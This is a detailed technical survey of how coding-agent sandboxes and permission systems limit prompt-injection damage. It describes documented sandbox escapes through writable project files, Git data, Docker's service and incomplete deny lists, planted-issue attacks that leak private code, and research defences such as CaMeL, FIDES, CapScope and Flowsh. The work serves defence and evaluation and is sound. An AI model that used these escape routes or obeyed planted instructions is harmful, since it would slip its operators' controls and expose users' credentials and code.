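A sandbox limits what a program can reach, and CAPER's container is one example. Some coding agents run most shell commands in a sandbox and keep the results without asking anyone. This can be safe because a sandbox, unlike a permission prompt, doesn't depend on someone judging the command correctly.

A false error report might lead an agent to install a package that looks for the developer's login keys and sends them to a stranger. In a sandbox, the install command still runs, but the operating system checks each attempt to open a file or make a connection against limits the harness set beforehand. Anthropic points out that these limits hold "regardless of what the model chose to run", even if a command does more than its name suggests. They therefore still apply when an attacker has completely deceived the model.

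A sandbox therefore weakens premise 3 of the common cause (tool calls run with the user's standing authority). The command still runs under the user's account, but with only part of the account's access. The sandbox has no record of who prompted the command, so it limits the user's own requests as much as a stranger's.

### How the limits work

On macOS, Claude Code, Codex and Cursor all use Seatbelt, which is part of the operating system. The harness writes a profile that lists permitted and forbidden operations, then starts the command under it. The profile also applies to every program the command starts. *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents*, by Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland, says that Cursor chose Seatbelt, even though Apple deprecated it in 2016, because containers would have run only Linux programs and virtual machines started too slowly and used too much memory.

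On Linux, Claude Code and Codex use bubblewrap, which gives a command its own view of the file system. Claude Code also cuts the command off from the user's network. Cursor combines two Linux kernel features, Landlock to restrict access to files and seccomp to block dangerous requests to the kernel.

Most development work needs some network access, so Claude Code runs a proxy outside the sandbox. Commands send their web requests to the proxy, which checks each destination's name against a list. Programs that can't use a proxy, including most database drivers, can't connect.

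A container gives a program a separate file system and network but normally shares the host's kernel, so a flaw in the kernel may let the program escape. A virtual machine has its own kernel, which makes the separation stronger. gVisor falls between the two and handles a container's requests in an extra kernel. Google's *Sandboxing in Gemini CLI* describes gVisor as the strongest isolation Gemini CLI offers.

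A sandbox's default rule also matters because it determines what happens when the designers overlook an operation. Daniel Vaughan's *Codex CLI Sandbox Internals* (2026) shows that Codex's macOS profile denies everything and then adds exceptions. If its designers forget an operation that developers need, a legitimate tool fails and someone reports it. A profile that allows everything by default has to list each dangerous operation, and any the designers forget stay allowed until someone finds them.

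### Why file and network limits need each other

If the sandbox restricts only file access, the malicious package can't change anything outside the project, but it can usually still read the developer's login keys and send them out over the network. Sandboxes tend to restrict writing much more than reading, because ordinary tools need to read files all over the system.

With network limits alone, the package could not send the keys directly, but it could add instructions to a file that the developer's terminal runs at start-up. Those instructions would run outside the sandbox, with full network access, the next time the developer opened a terminal. Claude Code lets users switch off the file limits and keep the network limits. Anthropic warns that a command could then change Claude Code's own settings to give itself more access on the next run.

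### The defaults of four products

The defaults below come from vendor documentation dated from June to November 2026. The earliest is OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, which covers Codex, and the latest is Cursor's *Run Modes*.

| Product | Sandbox on by default? | Where sandboxed commands can write | Network access from the sandbox | Local MCP servers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code | No | Working folder and a temporary folder | None until someone approves a destination | Outside |
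| Codex | Yes | Workspace and temporary folders | None | Outside, as of January 2026 |
| Cursor | Yes, for shell commands that can work within it | Workspace and temporary folders | A long list of package sites, code hosts and other services | Outside |
| Gemini CLI | No | Project folder (macOS profile) | Open | Depends on the type of sandbox |

The two products that leave the sandbox off by default differ once a user turns it on. Claude Code's list of allowed network destinations starts empty, and the user or the action classifier decides whether to allow each new one. Gemini CLI's standard macOS profile leaves the network open, a gap that file limits alone can't close. Google stopped serving Gemini CLI to consumer accounts on 18 June in favour of a newer product, Antigravity, but business licences and paid API keys still work (Google, 2026). Antigravity's sandbox was also off by default,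 and was available only on macOS, according to its documentation as quoted by DeepakNess.

Reading is largely unrestricted in all four, although a container for Gemini CLI would normally hold only the project. Anthropic warns that its default settings leave credential files readable. Since October 2026, Cursor users have been able to require approval for reading outside the workspace, but by default no approval is needed.

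Users may also have less protection than they think. By default, Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox if a component the sandbox needs is missing. When a sandboxed command fails, the model can propose retrying it outside the sandbox, and a matching allow-rule approves the retry without a prompt. If someone wrote a broad rule to reduce prompts and later turned on the sandbox, that rule may still let commands run outside it without the user being asked. Anthropic offers a strict setting that disables these retries.

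### Where MCP servers run

Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands. Local MCP servers run outside it with the user's full access, and so do hooks, which are scripts the harness starts automatically. The built-in file tools also run outside it and follow permission rules instead, so blocking sandboxed commands from reading a folder doesn't block the model's file-reading tool. Cursor also sandboxes only shell commands, and it sends most MCP calls to a classifier. OpenAI's documentation describes approval rules for MCP calls with side effects, and according to Bolin's January account, the servers run outside the sandbox. Gemini CLI can sandbox individual tools, which probably leaves local MCP servers outside, or the whole program, which should put them inside.

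Ordinary bugs in MCP servers can let an attack bypass the sandbox. If a planted issue led a model to exploit the argument flaw in Anthropic's Git server, the server would overwrite a file from outside the sandbox, where the limits on shell commands would not apply.

To contain local MCP servers, a user has to run the whole agent in a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's separate sandbox runtime. Anthropic says the shell sandbox alone is not enough for fully unattended work. No local sandbox can contain a remote MCP server, because the server runs on someone else's computer.

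### How far sandboxing reduces prompts

In October 2025, Anthropic reported that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in testing. Betts and colleagues report that sandboxed agents in Cursor stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. The two figures probably measure different things, and each depends on how often the product interrupted people before sandboxing.

Neither figure measures how many attacks a sandbox stops. Removing an approval prompt is safe only if the sandbox contains whatever the command does. Relying on the sandbox instead of a prompt is reasonable for a test that reads and writes inside one project.

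### Seven ways out of four products

*The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) describes seven flaws that Pillar Security found in Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity. In almost every case, the agent stayed within the sandbox's limits but caused harm through something outside it. Pillar sells software that monitors such interactions on developers' machines, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion that sandboxes are not enough. However, the coding agents' vendors accepted most of the findings as security flaws.

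Antigravity's macOS sandbox profile allowed everything it did not forbid. The list of forbidden actions was incomplete, and Pillar used macOS features that were not on it to run programs outside the sandbox. Cohen and colleagues argue that an agent makes such gaps more dangerous because it can keep trying and combine features in ways the profile's developers did not expect.

Four of the findings involve a project file that the agent could write and another program later ran. In Cursor, for instance, the agent could replace the copy of the Python interpreter that many projects keep. The editor's Python extension, which the sandbox didn't cover, would then run the replacement to check the project's Python version. The other three cases used an editor task, a hook and a folder of Git data. Cursor already protected Git's usual folder, but Git accepts the same data under other names, so the Git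 case also involved an incomplete list of protected folders.

Codex had a list of commands that could run without approval because they seemed only to read data. One of them, which displays changes recorded in Git, can also write files or start other programs when run with certain options, but Codex checked only the command's name.

The last flaw involved Docker, widely used software for running containers. Docker's background service has broad access to the machine and takes requests from other programs. The agent could ask this service, which ran outside the sandbox, to start a container with access to the user's files. Pillar Security says Cursor users were exposed only if they had also turned on network access for automatic commands.

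The vendors' responses come from Cohen and colleagues, with details of Cursor's fixes from Rapid7's *CVE-2026-73217* and Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-48124*.

| Class of flaw | Product | Vendor's response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Incomplete list of forbidden operations | Antigravity | Google accepted the report but lowered its severity |
| Project file: Python program | Cursor | Fixed in version 3.1.2 |
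| Project file: Git data | Cursor | Fixed in version 3.0.0 |
| Project file: hook | Cursor | Fixed in version 3.0.0; severity 8.5 out of 10 |
| Project file: editor task | Antigravity | Google accepted the report but lowered its severity |
| Command judged by name | Codex | Fixed in version 0.95.0; OpenAI paid a bounty for a high-severity flaw |
| Privileged local service | Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI | Cursor fixed it; Pillar sums up the answer on Codex as "not intended, but not a bug either" |

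Cohen and colleagues mark the Docker flaw as fixed for all three products, but they link only to Cursor's advisory. NVD's *CVE-2026-73218 Detail* describes what appears to be the same flaw in Cursor, which gave an agent access to the user's home folder and let it run commands on the host. For Codex users who also have Docker, the "fixed" label alone doesn't confirm that Codex was patched.

According to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*, Google did not patch its two Antigravity flaws. Google lowered their severity because it considered them difficult to exploit, since an attacker must first trick the user or get them to trust a repository containing planted instructions. That is a fair point about how often an attack would succeed. Pillar's demonstrations of the Docker flaw don't show how often planted text would work, because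 they gave the agent explicit instructions.

The need to deceive the model first is a weaker reason to leave a sandbox flaw open. A sandbox is meant to limit the damage after someone has deceived the model, so a rating that counts the deception as a major obstacle depends partly on the assumption that the other defences will work. Cursor's hook flaw was rated high even though it also depended on a hostile project or a file written by the agent.

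### Faults that vendors can fix

Each of the four classes has a known remedy. A profile can deny by default. The harness can check a command's options and likely effects as well as its name. It can also block access to local services unless the user needs them. For project files, the most complete remedy is to run helper programs, such as the Python extension, under the same limits as the agent.

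Most products instead protect a list of sensitive files. Claude Code's sandbox blocks changes to its own settings, editor settings and parts of Git's data, and it now also protects Git data stored under other names. Codex makes Git's folder read-only and, if the folder is replaced by a pointer, protects the data it points to. These rules would stop several of Pillar's attacks, but a list can be incomplete. On Linux, Anthropic's sandbox runtime builds its list only at launch, so it doesn't cover a repository the agent downloads later in the session.

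Similar faults have appeared elsewhere, including the sandbox escapes in the Black Hat survey. The Hacker News' *Critical Cursor Flaws Could Let Prompt Injection Escape Sandbox and Run Commands* (2026) reports two more in Cursor. Cato AI Labs found both flaws, which scored 9.8 out of 10, and Cursor fixed them in version 3.0. AkitaOnRails' *AI-Jail* (2026) describes an independent agent sandbox that automatically made Docker's service available inside it. A user reported the problem in July 2026, and the maintainer released a version that does this only if the user asks.

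A virtual machine makes some of these faults less likely, but it still exchanges files with the host. Imperva's *CopyEscape* found a flaw in this exchange in Docker's product for running agents in small virtual machines. When a user copied files out of a hostile sandbox, the copying program could write them somewhere the user had not chosen, which could lead to code running on the host. The attack did not have to break through the virtual machine.

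### Harm that any sandbox permits

A sandbox keeps an agent from directly changing most of the machine, and a host program can run under limits too. So Cohen and colleagues go too far when they conclude that an agent that can write other systems' future inputs "was never sandboxed in the first place". But even a flawless sandbox can't prevent harm done with only the access the agent needs for its work.

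An agent can still act outside its sandbox through a remote account. When an issue planted by Invariant Labs exposed private repositories, all the important changes happened on GitHub's servers, through requests made with a valid token. A sandbox on the developer's machine can block GitHub altogether, but if the agent is allowed to use GitHub, the sandbox doesn't change the token's permissions.

Keeping the token itself out of the sandbox helps prevent its theft. In Anthropic's cloud sessions, a proxy outside the sandbox holds the user's GitHub token and issues limited credentials to the agent. On a local machine, Claude Code can give a command a placeholder, which the proxy replaces with the real credential when a request goes to a permitted destination. A malicious package could then steal only the placeholder. During the session, however, it could still send harmful requests to that destination,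 and the proxy would add the real credential to them. Only a narrower token would limit what those requests could do.

Data can also leave through an approved destination. A developer who allows a code-hosting site so that the agent can download packages has probably also allowed uploads to an attacker's account on the same site. Anthropic gives GitHub's main domain as an example. That domain is on Cursor's default allowlist, along with several large storage services where anyone can rent space. Claude Code's proxy normally checks only the destination's name, not the encrypted contents of the request, and Anthropic warns that a program may be able to disguise where its traffic is going.

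A shorter list of allowed destinations reduces exposure but needs more upkeep. OpenAI describes a middle course in its own use of Codex, where it allows expected destinations, blocks known unwanted ones and requires approval for the rest. Codex web searches use stored results by default instead of fetching live pages. This makes it harder for someone to plant text on a page just before the agent reads it, but OpenAI still advises users to treat the results as untrusted.

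Finally, the agent has to be able to change the project. A hostile issue could lead it to weaken a login check by editing only the files it was asked to work on. If the developer merges the change, the weakened check reaches the project's users even though nothing escaped the sandbox. Anthropic accepts that any isolation with a writable project folder has this limit, including a virtual machine. Docker says that agents in its sandboxes can change build scripts and Git hooks in the shared folder. Zed, a code editor with its own sandbox, warns that files an agent has changed may run later when the user works in an ordinary terminal, and recommends reading the changes before running `git commit`. But reviewers may miss a small weakness in a large change.

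### What strict limits cost

Developers accept these gaps partly because strict limits get in the way of work. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) measured how much by testing 12 models, each with a fixed harness, on 89 command-line tasks from the Terminal-Bench 2.1 benchmark. Each model attempted every task three times under each of three policies, for a total of 9,612 scored runs.

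Under the open policy, the agent had full administrator rights, an unrestricted network and a writable file system. The middle policy removed only the administrator rights. The strict policy also allowed network access only to 205 domains and the agent's harness vendor, made the file system read-only outside a few folders, and blocked ways to regain privileges. Nobody told the agents about the limits, which they encountered only as errors.

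All 12 models had lower success rates under the strict policy. Grok 4.5's success rate fell the least, by 7.1 percentage points, but its average cost per task rose by 167.3%. Claude Sonnet 5's fell the most, by 18.3 points, and its cost rose by 21.4%. GPT-5.6 Luna had the smallest cost increase, 16.0%, but its success rate fell by 18.0 points. With only three attempts per task, small differences between models mean little.

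Part of the loss was unavoidable. Seven tasks required something that the strict policy forbids, so no agent could have completed them. Without those tasks, the losses ranged from 2.4 to 13.5 points. The average results for the remaining 82 tasks show which restrictions mattered most:

| Outcome | Open | No administrator rights | Strict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Success | 72.5% | 66.9% | 65.1% |
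| Ran out of time | 12.0% | 14.5% | 16.4% |
| Wrong solution | 12.8% | 15.5% | 15.5% |
| Stopped early | 2.4% | 2.6% | 2.7% |

About three quarters of the fall in success came from removing administrator rights. A coding agent on a developer's laptop usually runs under an ordinary account without those rights, so the better comparison for that developer may be between the second and third columns. There, the file and network limits, together with the extra privilege restrictions, lowered success by another 1.8 points. On 32 tasks whose standard solution no longer worked under the strict policy, the average cost was 1.75 times the open policy's without administrator rights and 2.59 times under the full set of limits.

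Much of the expense came from agents working around a block. Davidovich and colleagues ran two tasks 100 times each under the open and strict policies with GPT-5.6 Luna. Under the strict policy, the typical cost of both tasks roughly tripled, mostly because the agent built software from source or found substitute data. One task's success rate stayed at 84%, while the other's fell from 90% to 29%. Across the full set, runs that met a network block had an average of 10.5 refusals.

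Better error messages would probably reduce this waste. Betts and colleagues saw Cursor's agent repeat a blocked command without asking for more access. They changed the harness to report which restriction had blocked the command and sometimes suggest requesting permission, and the agent performed significantly better in their tests. The agents in *Permission Denied* did not get such explanations and could not request an exception, so the benchmark may overstate the loss in products that offer both. However, a person or a classifier must again decide whether to allow each exception.

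## Limiting what the agent may do and tracking where its data came from

A sandbox on a developer's laptop doesn't change what the agent's GitHub token permits on GitHub's servers. Limiting harm there requires restricting the agent's authority, which can be done in three ways that discussions of agent security often merge. The developer can give the agent less authority for everything it does. The harness can grant access only while a task needs it. Or the harness can track where data came from, and allow an action that the user's request led to but block the same action if a stranger's GitHub issue led to it.

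Giving the agent fewer permissions, and for less time, weakens premise 3 of the common cause, because the agent no longer holds all of the user's standing authority. Only tracking where the data came from addresses premise 4, that no deterministic check ties an action to the party who asked for it.

### Less authority for everything

The developer of the date library used one GitHub token for everything. GitHub also offers fine-grained tokens, which cover only the repositories the developer selects and have separate read and write permissions for code, issues and proposed changes. If the token covered only the date library, GitHub would refuse the request for private code.

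The token closes only that route. Through its shell, the agent may still be able to run GitHub's command-line program, which the developer has signed in to with full access, or read copies of private projects on the same disk. The narrow token can also interfere with legitimate work. If a private project depends on the date library, the agent can't check whether its fix would break that project.

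With a read-only token, the agent could read the issue and prepare the fix on the laptop, but the developer would have to publish it. In Invariant Labs' demonstration, this would have stopped Claude from disclosing private data in a public proposal. But a read-only token that covers every repository still lets the agent read private code, which it could then leak in another way, such as through a web request.

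Short-lived credentials mainly protect against theft, because a stolen token soon stops working. They do little against malicious instructions in an issue, because the agent itself misuses the token within minutes, while it is still valid.

Developers can also separate reading from acting. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) proposes confining ordinary sub-agents to a sandbox that is offline by default and has few tools, and giving more privileged agents short-lived permissions for a defined job. A sub-agent that reads issues but has no access to private code can't leak that code. But the agent that makes the fix still needs information from the issue, and a free-text summary from the sub-agent that read it may include the hostile request. How well the separation works therefore depends on how strictly developers limit what the sub-agent can pass on.

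### What MCP's authorization rules settle

MCP's authorization rules govern how a client gets a token for a remote server and what the token covers. The November 2025 revision added incremental scope consent, which lets a server request more access when a call needs it. For example, a client can start with permission to read issues and ask the user for permission to write only when the agent first proposes a change.

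The revision of 28 July 2026 addresses the risk that, when a client logs in through many authorization servers, a malicious one could pass off its response as another's. The Agentic AI Foundation, which oversees MCP, explains that clients must now check the issuer's name whenever a login response includes it. Credentials from one authorization server also remain tied to that server. A client that registers itself automatically must declare whether it is a web or an installed application, so that the authorization server can apply the right checks.

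The same revision removed sessions from the protocol. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), a server that needs to remember something between calls now issues a handle and receives it back as an ordinary tool argument. If the model fills in that argument, planted text could lead it to supply a different handle. A server should therefore check that the caller's token covers whatever the handle refers to, and not treat the handle as permission. Anthropic said in *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) that it was rolling out support for the revision across its Claude products.

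These rules don't cover why the model made a call, so a call prompted by the hostile issue can still satisfy them. Each application still decides which scopes to request, whether to give them up after a task, and when to ask the user about a particular call. The server's developers decide how finely to divide the scopes, so a client can't request access to one repository if the server only offers access to all of them or none. The rules also don't apply to local servers that take a token from their environment, as the GitHub server in the date example does.

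### Permissions for one task

Users often approve an action for one purpose, and the approval remains in force after that purpose has ended. *When Consent Outlives Context* (2026), which examined how eight production coding agents store approvals, calls this residual authority. An approval may also fail to match the action in the first place. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collected 17 security advisories for fixed flaws in three agent products. In 12 of them, the approval did not cover what the agent then did, and in the other 5 it remained in force after the facts it depended on had changed. The sample is small, but it suggests that matching permissions to exact actions matters at least as much as making them expire.

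Two 2026 proposals try to replace standing access with capabilities that the harness holds for the agent. The first is CapScope, from *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026). Each capability combines a type of action (read, write or execute) with a rule about what the action may touch. One might allow writing to files in the source folder, and another might allow running the project's test program. The harness resolves links and shortcuts in a file path before applying the rule. It also splits compound commands and checks each part, so permission to run the tests doesn't cover another command attached to the test command.

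CapScope sets these permissions before the agent reads any file. A separate model call receives only the user's request and the names of the project's files, and predicts what the task will need. Ordinary code checks the prediction and turns it into a fixed upper limit for the session. When the main agent delegates a subtask, it requests permissions for the sub-agent, and the harness grants only those within the limit. Planted text can't raise the limit because the harness stores the limit outside the model's context. The user can approve additional permissions, and all permissions expire when the session ends.

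In Bouras and colleagues' example, one sub-agent runs the tests and another edits the source code. An attacker has planted a notice in the test output that a signing key has changed, with instructions to write a new key, which the attacker controls, into a source file. A single list of permissions for the whole task would allow this edit, since the repair requires changes to source files. CapScope blocks it because the sub-agent that read the notice can't write anything.

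Bouras and colleagues tested this with qwen3.5-flash on five small Python bugs. They planted text in five kinds of places and ran each combination three times.

| Permissions | Planted action carried out | Repairs completed | Average time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unrestricted | 47 of 75 runs | 72 of 75 | 145 seconds |
| Fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 seconds |
| One list written for the task | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 seconds |
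| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 seconds |

Tailoring the permissions to the task helped somewhat, but most of the improvement came when CapScope divided them among the sub-agents. CapScope completed no fewer repairs than the single tailored list did, although its runs took much longer, partly because the model kept retrying blocked actions. All three successful attacks came through AGENTS.md. Bouras and colleagues explain that a grant can be wider than its subtask needs, and that planted text can influence which permissions the main agent requests for a sub-agent. The bugs were tiny, so the results may not carry over to long tasks, where the initial prediction is more likely to omit something.

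In the date example, CapScope would have to predict the permissions from a request to fix whatever the newest issue reports. Neither the request nor the file names show which file has the bug, so the predicted permissions would probably cover the whole source folder, but they would not need to include private repositories. If the harness also applied the limit to calls to the GitHub server, which was not tested with the prototype, it would block the theft of private code. A legitimate fix that needed a new package or a change outside the source folder would have to wait for the developer's approval.

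The other proposal, Portico (*Lingering Authority*, Santos-Grueiro, 2026), focuses on when a permission should end. Somebody first writes a task contract that lists what the agent can access at the start, what it can request later, what stays forbidden, and which events end a temporary permission. Each capability covers a particular tool, resource and effect. When Portico grants one, it gives the agent a handle that the agent must present with each call.

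In one example, an agent adds a time-out setting to a program. The agent starts with access to one source file and its tests, and the contract lets it request access to a second source file. Once the tests pass, Portico withdraws access to the second file and rejects the old handle. The model can't keep a permission by saying it still needs it, because Portico responds only to trusted events, such as the result of a test that Portico launched.

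Santos-Grueiro compared Portico with a version that granted the same permissions at the same moments but never withdrew them. Both completed the work in all ten runs. When the agent then tried to reuse its temporary access, Portico always blocked it and the other version always allowed it. This confirms that the mechanism works as designed, but doesn't measure how many real attacks expiry would prevent. Portico also recorded no forbidden actions in the main tests, but the contracts that set its rules also defined which actions counted as forbidden.

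The loss in completed tasks is easier to judge. On coding tasks that often needed extra access partway through, agents completed 161 of 185 runs with Portico, compared with 180 with a fixed list of allowed tools and paths. In a further test on real repositories, they completed 31 of 42 combinations of task and model set-up with Portico, and all 42 with a version whose permissions lasted for the whole task. Some permissions ended too early, and the agent had no way to get them back or did not ask.

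If the developer of the date library used Portico, the agent's permission to change the code could end when the leap-year tests passed. A hostile comment that the agent read afterwards could no longer lead it to edit the library. But the agent would need a new permission if a colleague then asked for a small correction. While a permission is active, neither system distinguishes the user's request from a stranger's, so a hostile issue can still lead the agent to misuse whatever access the fix requires.

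### CaMeL: planning before reading

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, records where data came from. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains the design and gives an example in which an agent finds Bob's email address in a chat channel and sends him a message about a meeting.

1. A privileged model receives the user's request but none of the chat messages. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, which reads the channel, extracts Bob's address and sends the message.
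2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and fetches the chat messages. It gives them to a second, quarantined model, which has no tools and can only return an address.
3. The interpreter labels the address with its sources and with who may read it. Anything the program computes from the address inherits these labels.
4. Before the interpreter sends the message, a policy written in ordinary code examines the tool, the values and their labels, then allows or blocks the call.

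A stranger's message in the channel can't add a step to the program, because the model that writes the program never sees it. The stranger could still trick the quarantined model into returning the wrong address. The labels and the policy are meant to catch this, for example by blocking private information from being sent to an address that came from an untrusted message.

*Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and chat tasks with planted instructions. Without a defence, Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 61.9% of the tasks, and 41.5% of the attacks succeeded. With CaMeL, no attack succeeded, but the model completed only 30.9% of the tasks. To save computing time, Hu and colleagues limited the privileged model to three attempts instead of ten. They note that CaMeL's original paper reported about 35% with ten attempts,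 so the lower limit explains little of the loss.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) says instead that CaMeL maintains "comparable task performance". Any loss in performance probably depends on the model, since the privileged model has to write a working program without seeing the data. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested an extended version of CaMeL with five models and found that more capable models tended to lose less performance, with a modest loss for the strongest.

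CaMeL's protection can fail when agents delegate to each other. In one demonstration, one agent read job applications from a database, a second coordinated the work, and a third sent notifications. CaMeL protected each agent individually. The coordinating agent included a summary of the applications in its request to the third agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. An instruction hidden in the database became part of that trusted request, and the third agent emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. A proposed extension to CaMeL sends instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels. On the benchmark used to test it, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and none with the extension. The gap between agents rarely mattered in the benchmark, but an attacker who knows about it can target it.

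In the date example, the privileged model would receive only the instruction to fix the newest issue. It could write a program that fetches the issue, has the quarantined model choose a file and write a correction, runs the tests and proposes the change. No step would open a private repository, so the stranger's request for private code would have no effect.

But the legitimate fix becomes much harder. If the tests fail for an unexpected reason, the privileged model can't read the error and look elsewhere for the cause, because the test output is untrusted. The correction is also untrusted, since the quarantined model wrote it after reading the stranger's text. A strict policy would stop the agent from saving or running the correction, while a lenient one would allow code influenced by a stranger into the library.

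### FIDES: deciding step by step with labels

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's FIDES, which lets the model choose each step after seeing the last, as an ordinary agent does, instead of requiring a complete plan in advance. The harness gives each piece of data two labels, one for whether it is trusted and one for who may read it. Combined data counts as untrusted if any part is untrusted, and only people who may read every part may read the combination.

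When a tool returns untrusted data, the harness stores it in a variable and shows the main model only the variable's name. The main model can pass the variable to another tool without reading it, or have an isolated model extract something from it. The main model can also open the variable, but the whole conversation then becomes untrusted and the policy blocks important actions.

FIDES also takes into account how much information an answer can carry. If the isolated model may only answer yes or no, or choose from a short list, the sender of an untrusted email can influence the answer but can't put an instruction into it. A policy can therefore let the main model act on the answer even though it came from untrusted content.

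On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and none against FIDES with its policies on. Without attacks, the ordinary agent completed an average of 84% of its tasks across the four environments, and FIDES completed 50%. The 8% lead that Costa and colleagues emphasise is over a "basic planner", which is the ordinary agent under similar policy checks and averaged 42%. With a stronger model, o1, that lead rose to 16%. The tests also gave FIDES unusually accurate labels, because Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if the benchmark contained an attack on it, but a real developer doesn't know where the attacks will be.

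FIDES would suit the date example better than a fixed plan. The isolated model could read the issue and pick the affected file from a list of the library's files, and the main model could then open that file without reading the issue. The AgentDojo tests did not include such restricted answers. The labels for readers would also let the developer keep a token for all repositories. Even if a deceived agent opened private code, the policy would stop it from putting that code into a public proposal. However, the policy would also block a legitimate proposal if the agent had consulted a private project to check its fix, because everything the agent wrote afterwards would inherit the private label.

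### When the issue has to shape the fix

The main objection to these designs, as the date example shows, is that a coding agent has to change its plan in response to what it reads. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) argues more generally that standard ways of separating a privileged model from untrusted data work only for some tasks.

To measure the problem, Hu and colleagues took 232 real bug reports from the benchmark SWE-bench Lite and added instructions to create or delete a file. An undefended agent using GPT-5.2 fixed 61.2% of the bugs and carried out 97.0% of the added instructions. With strict separation, in which nothing from the bug report could reach the model that edited the code, no attack succeeded, but the agent fixed no bugs.

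Their own design, Twin Agent, lets a little information through. One agent reads the report but can't act. At each step it can send a hint of up to 100 characters to a second agent, which edits the code but never sees the report. A separate check tries to block hints that look like attacks. This version fixed 62.5% of the bugs, and none of the original attacks succeeded. It cost about twice as much to run.

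Twin Agent lacks CaMeL's guarantee because it relies on a successful attack being hard to fit into a short hint. When Hu and colleagues optimised hostile hints and made the first agent forward them, 4.7% of the attacks succeeded. The second agent also reads the repository and command output directly. That is reasonable for a test of hostile issues, but it leaves the agent open to instructions planted in the code or in test output.

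CaMeL and FIDES check a tool call before it runs, but the harness often can't tell at that point what a shell command will do. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) argues that neither design gives a sound guarantee for agents that generate and run arbitrary code.

Microsoft researchers responded to this difficulty with Flowsh, a shell that tracks labels while a command runs (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, *Flowsh*, 2026). Flowsh runs each command in a sandbox and records which files the command opens and which servers it contacts. The command's output and any files it changes inherit the labels of everything it read. Flowsh holds back file changes until the command finishes, then applies them if the policy allows. It checks network requests before they leave, because they can't be undone once sent. The labels stay attached to the files, so they still mark untrusted data in later sessions.

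Kim and colleagues ran GPT-6.2 Sol three times on each of the 89 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. In one setting, each system asked for approval whenever it could not guarantee that an action was safe. In the other, nobody was available to approve anything.

| Protection | Tasks completed with approvals | Approvals per completed task | Tasks completed without approvals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
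| Sandbox that allows everything | 77.5% | 9.7 | 77.9% |
| Sandbox based on Claude Code's settings | 64.4% | 10.0 | 64.8% |
| Labels on the conversation only | 67.8% | 9.4 | 21.3% |
| Flowsh | 67.8% | 0.4 | 61.8% |

Labels were far more practical when they were based on watching what a command actually read than on assuming the worst about every command. About a quarter of Flowsh's failures on these tasks occurred because it stops every process when a command ends, including servers that the task needed to keep running. Those failures were unrelated to labels.

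A separate set of tests covered office work and software issues, with attacks planted in some of the inputs. Kim and colleagues assumed that the attacker fully controlled the model once it had read the planted text, so the results don't depend on how well the attack is worded or how well a model resists it. Without any approvals, Flowsh blocked all 40 attacks, while the sandbox based on Claude Code's settings let 3 of 39 through.

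The Terminal-Bench figures are probably too favourable for everyday coding, because Kim and colleagues labelled the task files and package repositories as trusted. Flowsh did worse on work that combined untrusted and confidential data, as the date example does when the agent can access private code. It completed 21 of 27 such runs when someone could approve actions, but only 6 when nobody could. One of these tasks was to fix a GitHub issue, which the agent failed without approvals even when it ran without any protection, so the tests provide little evidence about that case. In the shell, Flowsh also gives everything from one website the same label, so it can't distinguish a maintainer's code on GitHub from a stranger's issue.

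The results with approvals assume a perfect approver, who refuses every action that planted text has influenced and allows everything else. Real people are much worse at this, as Anthropic's test with 1,053 people showed. Flowsh might help them, because its requests for approval show which files or destinations are involved. In 39 of 45 attacks, its first request was about the attack. Kim and colleagues have not tested whether people decide better with this information.

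### Who writes the rules

All these systems need a policy that defines what is allowed, and most developers won't write one for every task. CapScope has a model predict which permissions a task needs, but in two of its seven failed runs the model left out permission to edit source files, which the repair required. Portico depends on written contracts. Santos-Grueiro reports that eight templates reproduced 35 of 36 contract structures in a test on new cases, but did not measure how long people take to write or review a contract.

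Systems that track origins need fewer rules per task, because a rule such as "untrusted data must not change start-up files" applies to every task. A vendor or company could supply a sensible set of these rules. But somebody still has to decide whose data to trust. A repository may include code from a maintainer, a regular contributor and a stranger whose change the maintainer accepted yesterday. If the harness trusts all of this code, the rules won't apply to text planted in it, and if it trusts none of it, the agent will need approval for much of its ordinary work.

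An agent can also spend time and money on a plan before a rule blocks it, even when the plan was certain to break that rule. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension of CaMeL checks the whole program before it runs and returns any violation to the privileged model, which can repair the plan. This suits rules about the order of steps, such as requiring an approval before a risky action. It is less useful when the right steps depend on what the agent finds.

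### Permitted actions with wrong content

A stranger might report that the date library wrongly rejects 29 February 2027. The library is right, because 2027 isn't a leap year, but an agent acting on the report may change the code to accept the date. The agent needs permission to edit that file for any genuine fix, so a narrow token, CapScope and Portico would all allow the change. A false claim like this also fits within Twin Agent's 100-character limit.

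The researchers mostly accept this limit. Bouras and colleagues say that CapScope does not make every permitted action safe. Costa and colleagues do not count an attack on FIDES as a real success if it only alters text, without changing the agent's steps or leaking private data. CaMeL or FIDES could block the edit with a policy that forbids untrusted data from influencing source code, but that policy would also block the genuine leap-year fix.

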